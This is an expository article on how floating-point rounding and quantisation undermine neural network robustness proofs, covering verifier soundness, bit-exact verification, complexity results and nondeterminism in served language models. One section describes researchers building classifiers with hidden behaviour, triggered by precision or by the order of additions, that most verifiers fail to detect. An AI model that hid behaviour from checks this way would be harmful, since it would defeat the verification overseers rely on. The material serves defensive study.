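*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) calls a method sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. Constraint solving and branch-and-bound are complete in principle, but bound propagation alone is not.

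### Two kinds of soundness

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical soundness, where whatever a verifier certifies is true of the idealised network, from practical soundness, where whatever it certifies is true of the deployed network.

Rounding can cause mistakes in both the verifier's calculations and the network's. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler et al., 2025) describes a mistake in the verifier. A Lipschitz-based certifier calculates a number $L$ such that moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the lead by at most $Ld$, and it approves $x$ if the lead at $x$ is greater than $L\varepsilon$. For a toy network with very small weights, an earlier certifier rounded $L$ to 0, which implied that the output could never change. The correct bound was about $7\times10^{-12}$, and the two classes were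 tied at the input 0, so the slightest change could decide between them.

Tobler and colleagues avoid this by calculating with exact fractions. Many other verifiers round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the exact value always stays inside the range. Both methods give theoretical soundness, but neither accounts for what happens when the network itself runs in binary32.

### Images that contradict a proof

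Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images that a deployed network misclassifies even though a verifier has ruled out such errors. They used MIPVerify, a complete constraint-based verifier whose solver works in binary64. They trained two networks to resist small changes to the input, one on the MNIST digits and one on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

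They darkened a test image until the verifier could only just certify it. They then used the verifier to find the allowed image where the correct class had the smallest lead, and made tiny random changes to it, keeping those that reduced the lead on the deployed network. They tried this on 32 images per dataset with five ways of running the same network in PyTorch:

| Implementation | MNIST, out of 32 | CIFAR-10, out of 32 |
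|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default convolution | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, standard convolution | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd convolution | 7 | 25 |

In total, 82 of the 320 attempts succeeded. They succeeded most often against Winograd convolution, a faster algorithm with larger rounding errors. The search started from images that the verifier could barely certify, so these rates don't apply to ordinary images. CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses bound propagation, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its looser bounds left a margin for rounding error.

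Jia and Rinard warn that leaving a buffer, by verifying the network for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and claiming robustness only for 0.09999, guarantees nothing. The rounding error depends on the network, and nobody has calculated whether it is smaller than the buffer. Other researchers have seen MIPVerify return NaN for some networks after pruning, which removes some of the weights.

### Interval bounds and the order of additions

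Szász and colleagues ask whether a verifier that rounds its bounds outwards is also sound for the deployed network. They study the simplest case, a sum of fixed numbers.

Their first result is that a verifier has practical soundness for sums if it adds the terms in the same order and format as the deployed network. At each addition, the verifier rounds the lower end of its range down and the upper end up, so the chip's rounded result must fall between them. The verifier's final range therefore contains the deployed result.

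The verifier's range can miss the network's actual result if the order of additions is unknown or varies. Suppose the verifier calculates $(1+1)+2^{24}$ in binary32. Every step is exact, so its range contains only $2^{24}+2$. If a chip starts with $2^{24}$ and adds the ones separately, each addition rounds back to $2^{24}$, so the result is outside the range. Szász and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every standard rounding rule. They prove the same for zonotopes, a refined form of bound propagation, even with a common technique that widens the ranges to allow for rounding.

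The verifier could use the order of addition that gives the smallest result, but no simple rule finds it. For $2^{24}$ and three copies of 1.25, adding the largest number first gives $2^{24}+6$, while adding it last gives $2^{24}+4$. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard in general.

### Networks that change when deployed

Whoever supplies the weights can exploit this gap. Szász and colleagues built versions of an MNIST classifier with hidden behaviour that appears only in some computing environments. One version scored 98.11% on test images in binary64 and 0.11% in binary32, while another was accurate in binary32 and failed in binary64. In three others, the hidden behaviour depended on the order of additions.

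They gave these networks to ten verifier configurations, covering eight methods. A configuration passed if it refused to certify any of 100 test images.

| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Configurations that noticed it |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest case | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder case | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest case | 0 of 10 |

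The order-dependent network that was hardest to trigger behaved normally in all eight environments that the researchers tried, so its hidden behaviour was only a possibility. Changing the number of images processed at once was enough to trigger the easiest one. In PyTorch on a GPU, its accuracy was 98.11% with ten images at a time and 0.11% with one.

Networks that nobody has tampered with seem much safer. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested the certificates of Tobler and colleagues on three binary32 networks. Counterexamples existed for all three, but only for $\varepsilon$ between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$. At the usual values, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found none.

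The same search did find counterexamples after Murray altered each network's weights to increase its rounding errors. The altered MNIST network still scored 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For CIFAR-10, at least 370 certificates (7.9%) were false. A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish the altered network from the original.

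Low precision also narrows the gap for ordinary networks. In binary16, Murray's search found counterexamples at radii of up to $9\times10^{-3}$. Bfloat16 rounds eight times as coarsely, so if the radius grows in proportion, some counterexamples would occur at around 0.07, half the standard radius of 0.141 for CIFAR-10. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that a proof over the real numbers can't be assumed to hold for a low-precision network.

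### The procedure

To carry a proof across, an engineer can do the following:

1. Fix the environment in which the network will run.
2. Find a number $E$ such that, for every allowed input, no score of the deployed network differs from the idealised score by more than $E$.
3. Check that the certified margin is greater than $2E$.

The factor of 2 is there because rounding can lower the correct class's score by $E$ and raise another class's score by $E$. If the certified margin is 0.15 and $E$ is 0.05, the correct class still leads by at least 0.05 everywhere in the region when the network is deployed, so the proof carries over. If $E$ is 0.08, the proof does not carry over, though the deployed network may still be robust.

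A Lipschitz-based certifier that starts from the deployed network's scores at $x$ must allow for rounding error twice, at $x$ and at the nearby input, so the lead at $x$ must exceed $L\varepsilon+4E$. With $L=1.2$, $\varepsilon=0.3$ and $E=0.02$, the lead must exceed 0.44.

Both networks must use the same stored weights. If the verifier checked binary32 weights and the engineer then converts them to bfloat16, $E$ must also include the effect of the conversion.

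### Fixing the environment

In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) use the term "implementation gap" for the difference between the verified object and the running program. Verifiers usually read the network from a file in ONNX, a common exchange format. Converting a network to ONNX is largely manual and unverified, and the file does not record the order of operations.

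The rest of the gap comes from the software and hardware that run the network:

- Parallel hardware may add terms in a different order each time.
- The software may choose an algorithm by itself. On GPUs, researchers have seen it switch between four ways of computing a convolution.
- It may merge neighbouring layers to save time, which changes the roundings.
- Mathematical libraries round functions such as the exponential differently.

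Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example of a function that loses a property when it is computed with rounding. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign activation, $x/(1+|x|)$, never decreases as $x$ increases. In binary32, the input 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. The chip rounds the denominator up from 16.00000286 to 16.00000381, so the denominator grows by a larger proportion than the numerator, and the quotient falls. A proof that relies on SoftSign never decreasing would be wrong for the deployed network.

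Fixing the environment therefore means writing down the number format, the rounding rule, the software version, the algorithm for each layer, the hardware and the batch size. Where a manufacturer does not document the order of additions, some tools can work it out from test results. Some libraries force the same result on every machine, but they run more slowly and take engineering effort, according to *TAO* (2025). Many services cannot fix all of these settings, which is one reason the same language model can answer the same prompt differently.

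### A rounding bound for one sum

The largest relative error of a single rounding is the unit roundoff $u$, which is $2^{-24}$ for binary32 and $2^{-8}$ for bfloat16. Each rounding multiplies a result by some factor between $1-u$ and $1+u$. In a unit that adds up $n$ products $w_ix_i$, each product goes through one rounding when the chip multiplies and at most $n-1$ when it adds. Multiplying at most $n$ such factors gives the standard bound

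$$|\text{error}|\;\le\;\frac{nu}{1-nu}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_ix_i|,\qquad\text{provided } nu<1.$$

For 1,000 terms in binary32, $nu$ is $1000\times2^{-24}\approx0.00006$, and the whole fraction is about the same. If the absolute values of the products add up to 50, the error is at most 0.003. If the products largely cancel and sum to only 0.5, the error can be as much as 0.6% of the result.

For the same sum in pure bfloat16, $nu$ is $1000/256\approx3.9$, so the condition fails and the formula gives no bound. It covers sums of at most 255 terms. The computed sum can also be badly wrong, since a running total of 1,000 ones in bfloat16 stops at 256.

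The bound holds for every order of additions, since no term goes through more than $n-1$ additions whatever the order. The example $1+1+2^{24}$ has two additions and no multiplications, so the error is at most slightly more than 2. The bound thus covers the result $2^{24}$, which the interval calculation missed. An engineer who knows the format but not the order can therefore get a valid bound without searching for the worst order, though it will be wider than necessary for most orders.

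The formula assumes that no number overflows or becomes too small for the format's full precision. It also assumes that the chip multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the products. Winograd convolution combines inputs before multiplying them, so it needs its own bound.

### Wider totals

The bound holds again if the chip adds up the 16-bit products in binary32 and rounds only the final total, as most chips do. The product of two bfloat16 numbers has at most 16 significant bits, so binary32 stores it exactly. The additions cause an error of at most 0.00006 times the sum of absolute products, and the last rounding adds at most 0.0039 times the total. In the example, where the absolute products sum to 50 and the total is 0.5, these errors are at most 0.003 and 0.002.

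Any intermediate total that the chip rounds to 16 bits counts at the higher rate, so the engineer has to check for these.

### How the error grows through the layers

Each layer passes on the errors of the layer before, as each step does in Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent networks. Let $e_\ell$ be the largest error in any unit of layer $\ell$, let $r_\ell$ be the new rounding error in that layer, and let $A_\ell$ be the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one unit. ReLU never enlarges an error, so

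$$e_\ell\le A_\ell\,e_{\ell-1}+r_\ell.$$

Suppose a network has 1,000 inputs, a hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units and an output layer. The absolute products in each hidden unit add up to at most 50, and the absolute weights into each output add up to 20. A verifier shows that no hidden value exceeds 2. In binary32, the rounding error in each hidden unit is at most $50\times0.00006=0.003$. The output weights can amplify this to $20\times0.003=0.06$, and rounding in the output layer adds at most $40\times0.00006=0.0024$. Two outputs can each be off by this total, so the certified margin between them must exceed about 0.12.

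If the network uses bfloat16 with binary32 totals, rounding the stored hidden values raises the hidden error to 0.011, and rounding the scores adds 0.16 to their error. The margin must then exceed about 0.75. Keeping the final scores in binary32 would lower that threshold to about 0.44, so it is worth checking where the software converts its results.

Five more layers with $A_\ell=20$ would multiply the error by 3.2 million. *LAMP* (2026), a paper on mixed-precision inference for language models, notes that worst-case bounds grow exponentially with depth, while the error of a single step is easier to control. For a network with dozens of layers, the bound is usually far too large to be useful.

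Rounding errors have less effect on networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants. An error in an early layer passes through the same later weights as a change to the input, so weights that limit the effect of an input change also limit the effect of the error. In binary32, these errors are thousands of times smaller than the input changes that the certificate covers.

*A Framework for Semi-Automatic Precision and Accuracy Analysis* (2020) describes an early tool that calculates rounding errors and passes them from layer to layer, though the tool uses one precision for the whole network.

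### Average-case estimates

Actual errors are usually far below the worst case, because some roundings go up and others go down. If they behaved like independent coin tosses, the total error would grow with about $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$.

*Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) compares worst-case and probabilistic bounds for sums of products. In one pair, the factor $\sqrt n$ in the worst-case bound becomes $\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}$ in the probabilistic one, where $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. With $\delta=10^{-16}$ the new factor is below 9, while $\sqrt n$ is about 32 for 1,000 terms. In experiments, the probabilistic estimate was up to a hundred times tighter, but the actual error exceeded it for long lists of non-negative numbers.

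The bfloat16 total of ones shows why that can happen. Once the total is stuck, every addition rounds away a 1, so the errors all have the same sign and don't cancel. *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) also warns that the usual assumptions about random rounding may not hold in practice.

An estimate of this kind is useful for choosing a number format, but it is a poor basis for a robustness proof, which has to cover inputs that an attacker chooses. Jia and Rinard's search kept trying small changes until the rounding errors added up in the wrong direction, and a low probability per input does not protect against someone who tries many inputs.

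### How the verification competition handles rounding

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each tool must prove a property or produce a counterexample. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

The organisers of the 2025 neural network verification competition found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and not on another. Their report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), therefore gives the scores twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that miss by up to one millionth. Two tools, NNV and nnenum, swapped places in the ranking. Excluding SobolBox, which relies on sampling and does not give proofs, the tolerance raised the number of answers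 counted as wrong from 7 to 58. In nearly all of the new errors, a newly accepted counterexample contradicted a tool's proof.

Such a tolerance is a problem because it changes the property being checked, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another correctly finds a counterexample to the relaxed one (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

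The 2026 rules therefore allow no tolerance for the input. The organisers run each counterexample on a CPU with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and can show that another tool's proof is wrong. If the output falls short of a violation by at most $10^{-4}$, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that claimed a proof.

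This is fair to tools that prove theorems about the idealised network, and it makes the results repeatable. But a tool can keep its points for a proof that holds only in exact arithmetic, even if the network fails on hardware the organisers did not use. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also rounds, and that standardising it cannot settle borderline cases for every implementation. A tool's rank therefore gives little information about its practical soundness.

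### Verifiers that model the deployment

Few verifiers model how the network runs once deployed. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, accounts for floating-point arithmetic when PyRAT runs on a CPU, according to its developers.

Murray's certifier is the most direct implementation of the margin procedure. A deployed network has no useful Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make its outputs differ by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore uses the Lipschitz constant of the idealised network and separately bounds how much rounding can change the scores for every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The certifier first checks that no number can overflow, and it also accounts for rounding in its own calculation of the Lipschitz constant.

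The check that allows for rounding rejected every certificate for which Murray had found a counterexample, and it takes milliseconds per input on a CPU. Allowing for rounding weakened the results only slightly on four of the five groups of models. The loss was larger on CIFAR-10, but Murray recovered most of it, while keeping the guarantee, by running the network in binary64 before deployment and using the measurements to tighten the error bound.

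Murray also compared it with ERAN, an older verifier that accounts for floating-point arithmetic, on five image models in binary32. As distributed, ERAN's GPU version could certify almost nothing on four of them because its bounds on rounding error were too loose.

The method covers only fully connected networks whose activations the chip computes exactly, such as ReLU. This excludes sigmoid, tanh and softmax, so the method does not apply to transformers. Murray proved the theory with a proof-checking program, but the certifier is Python code that nobody has verified.

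Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network. General software verifiers can already apply the rules of floating-point arithmetic to C code. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and no verdict in the rest. The verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

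Both approaches become easier if the network uses integers. The order of integer additions does not affect the result as long as nothing overflows, so a verifier can reason about the exact bits the chip computes.

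## Verifying the quantised network directly

If a network runs entirely on integers, a verifier can work directly on the integers that the chip computes, so an engineer does not have to prove something about the idealised network and then leave a margin for rounding. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, give Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, designed for 8-bit networks, as an example of such a deployment. The method covers few language models, because a "4-bit" language model usually stores only its weights in 4 bits and does its arithmetic in floating point.

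A quantised network with inputs of a fixed size has only finitely many possible inputs, so a program can in principle settle any question about it by trying them all. In practice there are far too many to test. There are $256^{784}\approx10^{1888}$ greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, and even if each pixel may change by only one brightness step, one image has up to $3^{784}\approx10^{374}$ neighbours. A computer testing a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have tested about $4\times10^{26}$.

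### Writing the network as constraints on bits

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, built the first complete verifier for networks with more than one bit per number. Their networks use a fixed-point format with $F$ fraction bits, which stores a weight $w$ as the whole number $\bar w$ nearest to $2^Fw$. Each unit computes

$$\bar x_i=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\bar b_i+\mathrm{shift}_F\Big(\sum_j\bar w_{ij}\bar x_j\Big)\Big).$$

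The product of two numbers both scaled by $2^F$ is too large by a factor of $2^F$, so the chip shifts the sum right by $F$ bits and loses the last $F$ bits. It then adds the bias and clips the result to a fixed range that starts at 0. For example, with $F=4$, a weight of 0.3 becomes 5 and an input of 1.5 becomes 24. Their product is 120, which the shift reduces to 7. Adding a bias of 0.25, stored as 4, gives 11, which represents 0.6875, whereas exact arithmetic would give 0.7.

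The verifier writes each of these steps as a constraint on strings of bits. The strings must be long enough that no sum overflows. Adding 784 products of 8-bit numbers takes $2\times8+\log_2 784$ bits, or 26 after rounding up. As in constraint solving for idealised networks, the verifier then searches for an allowed input that the network misclassifies. It does this with an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical constraints.

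The way the formula groups the additions greatly affects the solver's speed. A chip adds the products one after another, and a formula that copies this is a long chain of additions. Giacobbe and colleagues instead split each sum in half repeatedly. Both formulas describe the same network, because regrouping integer additions does not change the result. They tested a classifier for MNIST digits with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and gave the solver 16 hours per image. With the chain, the median time was 3 hours 25 minutes at 6 bits, and the solver ran out of time at every higher precision. With repeated halving, the median was 18 minutes at 6 bits, 3 hours 41 minutes at 8 and almost 9 hours at 10. Three other solvers failed even at 6 bits.

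A proof of this kind applies to the chip only as far as the formula matches the chip's arithmetic. Giacobbe and colleagues define the shift as rounding towards zero, but the arithmetic right shift in their formula rounds down, and the two differ for some negative sums. With $F=1$, a sum of −1 becomes 0 under the definition and −1 under the shift, so a unit with a stored bias of 1 outputs 1 under the definition and 0 under the shift. Henzinger and colleagues add the bias before the shift instead of after it. Errors can also arise in copying the weights. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) notes that users must transpose PyTorch's stored quantised weight matrices before passing them to the verifier. Running the formula and the chip on the same few thousand inputs and comparing every bit would catch most such mistakes.

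*QVIP* (2022) turns a quantised network into an integer linear program, a system of linear constraints on whole numbers, instead of constraints on bits. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) bounds how far the quantised network can stray from the real-valued one, without encoding the quantised network exactly. This is closer to the margin procedure for floating point.

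### More bits do not always make a network more robust

One might hope that a proof at 8 bits would also cover 16 or 32, since more bits bring the network closer to the idealised one. Giacobbe and colleagues give a small counterexample. One output of their network is simply the input. The other is a constant, which the network calculates in four steps, dropping any fraction bits that do not fit:

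| Step | Exact | 3 fraction bits | 2 fraction bits | 1 fraction bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply 1/2 by 3/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Subtract from 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Multiply by 3/2 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Multiply by 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The network picks the class with the larger output, so it switches class where the input passes 3, 2 or 4, depending on the number format. If the input 1.5 can change by up to 1 in either direction, the largest allowed input is 2.5, which is above 2 but below 3 and 4. The network is therefore robust with one fraction bit, vulnerable with two, and robust again with three or with exact arithmetic. For the input 4.5 and changes of up to 2, only the version with two fraction bits is robust.

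The same thing happens in trained networks. Giacobbe and colleagues compared the quantised MNIST classifiers with the real-valued original, which they checked with Reluplex, a complete verifier for idealised networks. They could settle 244 images at every precision:

| Bits | Original robust, quantised vulnerable | Original vulnerable, quantised robust |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% |
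| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Most of the gap at 6 bits probably arises because the 6-bit network misclassified 26.6% of these images before any attack, and a misclassified image apparently counts as vulnerable. The differences at 9 and 10 bits are one image in each direction. Still, some images were robust at 7 bits and vulnerable at 9 and 10, and others were vulnerable at 7 and robust at 8. A proof of robustness at 8 bits therefore doesn't guarantee robustness at 6 or 32.

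Attacks do not always carry over either. Of those that fooled the original network, 6% failed against the 7-bit version and 20% against the 10-bit version. Someone who tests a quantised model with attacks prepared on the original will miss some of its weaknesses and will sometimes report one it does not have.

Bit-exact verification also works for properties other than robustness. In a second experiment, Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores from data that included their gender. They encoded two copies of the network in one formula to find the largest difference between the predictions for two students who differ only in gender. This difference was 15 points at 9 and 10 bits, 16 at 8, 17 at 7 and 22 at 6. The average prediction error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference.

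### How large a network the solvers can handle

Henzinger and colleagues made the method much faster. Before calling the solver, they calculate a range for each unit. This often shows that the unit will always output zero, always hit its upper limit or never reach either, so the formula needs no case distinction for that unit. They also give each number only as many bits as its range requires, and replace some multiplications with shifts of earlier results (6 times a number is 3 times it, shifted by one place). Their test network had the same layer sizes, 52,650 parameters and 6-bit numbers. The table compares how many MNIST images their method and the best version of the older method settled at each radius.

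| Radius | Older method | New method | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | 20 | 94 | 99 |
| 3 | 2 | 71 | 96 |
| 4 | 1 | 54 | 97 |

The median time for a solved image fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. Nearly all of the gain came from the ranges and the removal of impossible cases. Without removing impossible cases, the tool solved 88 images instead of 318, whereas without either one of the other two techniques it solved only two or three fewer. The radii are small, though. Researchers often test verifiers for idealised networks on the same digits at a radius of a tenth of the brightness range, about 25 steps of an 8-bit pixel.

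One reason for the difference is that rounding turns the ReLU's two straight lines into a staircase with a flat step for each output value. Methods for linear inequalities, which work well on idealised networks, are then much less effective.

Floating-point code is harder still to verify. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers, giving each 900 seconds of processor time per program, and the tools reached the correct verdict 11% of the time overall. The average tool was right in 42% of cases on single layers, but in fewer than 10% on every category of whole networks and in only 3% on control networks of 64 to 512 units taken from VNN-COMP. CBMC, the tool with the most correct verdicts, was right on 371 of the 912 programs but also reported 121 errors that did not exist.

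The tool ESBMC made no mistakes in these tests, but it settled only 16 of the 108 programs in one family. It proved safety only for the smallest networks in the family, those with fewer than 80 parameters, and for larger ones it succeeded only when a counterexample existed. The software has not improved steadily. The 2024 version settled 162 of the 912 programs correctly, the 2025 version 231 with ten wrong verdicts, and the 2026 version 114 with none wrong. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* used ESBMC on an 8-bit graph neural network (a network that takes a graph as input) with one layer of five hidden units.

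These are general tools for C programs, and a verifier built for neural networks would presumably do better. But Manino and colleagues mention verifiers that handle idealised networks with more than a million units, so bit-level proofs are still limited to networks several orders of magnitude smaller. Szász and colleagues name fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practical soundness, and judging by these figures, it is the more promising route for small networks.

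### Is the quantised problem harder in principle?

The slow progress could mean that the tools are immature or that the problem itself is harder. Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying a quantised network is PSPACE-hard if the property to check may refer to individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains NP, and most theorists believe it is larger. Verifying an idealised ReLU network is only NP-complete, so quantisation appeared to make the problem harder.

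The theorem does not apply to an 8-bit chip, because its proof builds networks whose units are $2^k$ bits wide, so that a single number can hold a whole table of truth values. The proof can use such wide units because the problem statement gives the width as a binary number. Writing $2^{30}$ takes only 31 binary digits, but a unit of that width would hold more than a billion bits. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, showed that the problem is NP-complete if the weights are already stored in the format, even for properties about individual bits.

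Deciding whether a quantised network can be attacked is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed attack by running the network on that input. For an idealised network, the input might be a real number that is hard to write down, so the evidence is instead a list of which ReLUs are active. Once these are fixed, the network is linear, and a polynomial-time method finds a suitable input.

The NP-hardness proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "X or not Y or Z". It turns the list into a network with one input for each variable. For the example clause, a unit computes $t=x+(1-y)+z$, and $\max(t,0)-\max(t-1,0)$ is 1 if any part is true and 0 otherwise. For $n$ clauses, a final ReLU subtracts $n-1$ from the sum of these results, so it outputs 1 only if all the clauses hold. Further units ensure that the inputs are 0 or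 1. The weights are so simple that rounding does not affect them, so the proof also works for a quantised network as long as its number format can represent the integers up to $n$.

Alsmann and colleagues attribute the higher complexity to the bit-level properties, while Henzinger and colleagues attribute it to the network. Together, the theorems show that the problem goes beyond NP only when it combines the network, the bit-level property and a width written in binary. Removing any one of them brings it back to NP. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible "without any asymptotic overhead". That is true of the complexity class, but the class leaves out polynomial factors, and nobody could have predicted from it that a 10-bit network takes thirty times as long to verify as a 6-bit one.

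| Network | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised, ReLU, fractions as weights | Linear inequalities on inputs and outputs | NP-complete |
| Quantised, ReLU, weights stored in the format | Linear inequalities or bit-level properties | NP-complete |
| Weights as fractions, width written in binary | Linear inequalities | NP-complete |
| The same, fixed-point or floating-point with a fixed exponent width | Bit-level properties | PSPACE-complete |
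| The same, any floating-point format | Bit-level properties | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| Idealised, with sigmoid or tanh | Linear inequalities | Unknown whether any program can decide it |
| Idealised transformer encoder | Does it accept any input? | Undecidable |
| Fixed-width transformer encoder | Does it accept any input? | Decidable, and NEXPTIME-hard in some cases |

NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Every entry is a worst-case result. Training an idealised network exactly is as hard as the existential theory of the reals, so it probably lies above NP as well.

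For smooth activations, quantisation makes the theory easier. The sigmoid contains an exponential, and *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that verifying idealised networks with sigmoid or tanh units is equivalent to an open problem that goes back to Tarski. Tarski found a method that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison, and asked whether one exists when exponentials are also allowed. *Verisig* (2018) shows that a method for sigmoid networks exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved claim in number theory, is true. It also shows that the question becomes decidable if one loosens all the constraints by a small fixed amount. In an 8-bit network, the sigmoid is a table with 256 entries, so verification is decidable without any unproved assumption.

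Transformers show the same pattern for a different reason. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study whether a given encoder accepts any input. No program can answer this for every idealised encoder. With a fixed-width format the question becomes decidable because rounding limits what attention can do, but answering it can still take an extremely large amount of computation. For a deployed model with a fixed context window, the question is decidable in any case because the model has finitely many inputs, though far too many to try.

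### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness does not establish how long a problem takes to solve. To get lower bounds on running time, theorists long assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c>0$. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) relies on it to bound the time needed for questions such as whether a ReLU network's output is ever positive. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis with algorithms that need only $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps.

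Running-time bounds that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported by it. The NP- and PSPACE-hardness results stand, because they only show that one problem can be translated into another. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recovers many of the lost bounds in a slightly weaker form by replacing the hypothesis with a conjecture from 1990. That conjecture is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$, and the new algorithms do not contradict it. The translation from 3-SAT above produces a network whose number of units $N$ is proportional to the number of variables and clauses. The hypothesis would have ruled out verifying all such networks in $2^{o(N)}$ steps, and the 1990 conjecture still rules out $2^{N^{0.99}}$.

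Other bounds start from the problem of finding $k$ nodes in a graph that are all connected to one another. They assume that FPT ≠ W[1], which roughly means that no algorithm for this problem can limit the faster-than-polynomial part of its running time to a factor that depends only on $k$. This follows from the Exponential Time Hypothesis but is now also used as an assumption in its own right. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) derives bounds from it directly.

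The refutation does not make verifiers faster. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that a problem benefits only if it translates into a 3-SAT formula with few variables, and that about $n\log n$ variables is already too many. Bit-exact verification needs a large formula. One image has at most $3^{784}\approx2^{1243}$ neighbours at radius 1, but a formula for a network with 52,650 weights needs at least tens of thousands of variables, so even an algorithm with a much smaller exponent per variable may be slower than trying every neighbour.

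The new algorithms are also faster than earlier ones only on impractically large formulas. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculates the size at which an improved version of Anthropic's method would overtake the best earlier algorithms. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, that size is about $2^{420}$ clauses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate is $2^{8.6\cdot10^9}$ variables.

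## Testing a language model at the precision in which it is served

Verifiers that account for rounding can handle small image classifiers and control networks but are far from handling language models. A claim such as "this model refuses to help with weapons" therefore rests on tests, in which a tester sends the model a set of prompts, labels the replies and reports a failure rate. That rate was measured on one build, meaning one set of stored weights together with the software and hardware that ran it. A widely used model runs as many builds at once, and the result may not hold for the others.

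### What changes from one build to the next

Builds of the same model can differ in several ways:

- *Weights.* A developer may store them in bfloat16, in 8 bits or in 4 bits. Two 4-bit builds can also differ from each other, because the number of weights that share a scale varies, and methods such as AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to choose the rounded values. The sample text can matter for safety, so *Q-resafe* (2025) compares models quantised with ordinary text, with examples that stress obedience and with harmful examples.
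- *Activations.* The values that pass between layers may have a different format from the weights.
- *Kernels.* These are the routines that carry out a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a particular chip, and they determine the order of the additions.
- *Batch size.* A server processes several users' requests together, and the number depends on how busy it is.
- *Compiler.* The program that translates the model's code into chip instructions may change the precision of intermediate results to save time.

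### Eighty answers to one prompt

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the program running a language model picks each next token. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

A language model often gives different replies to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which an open model with 235 billion parameters received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

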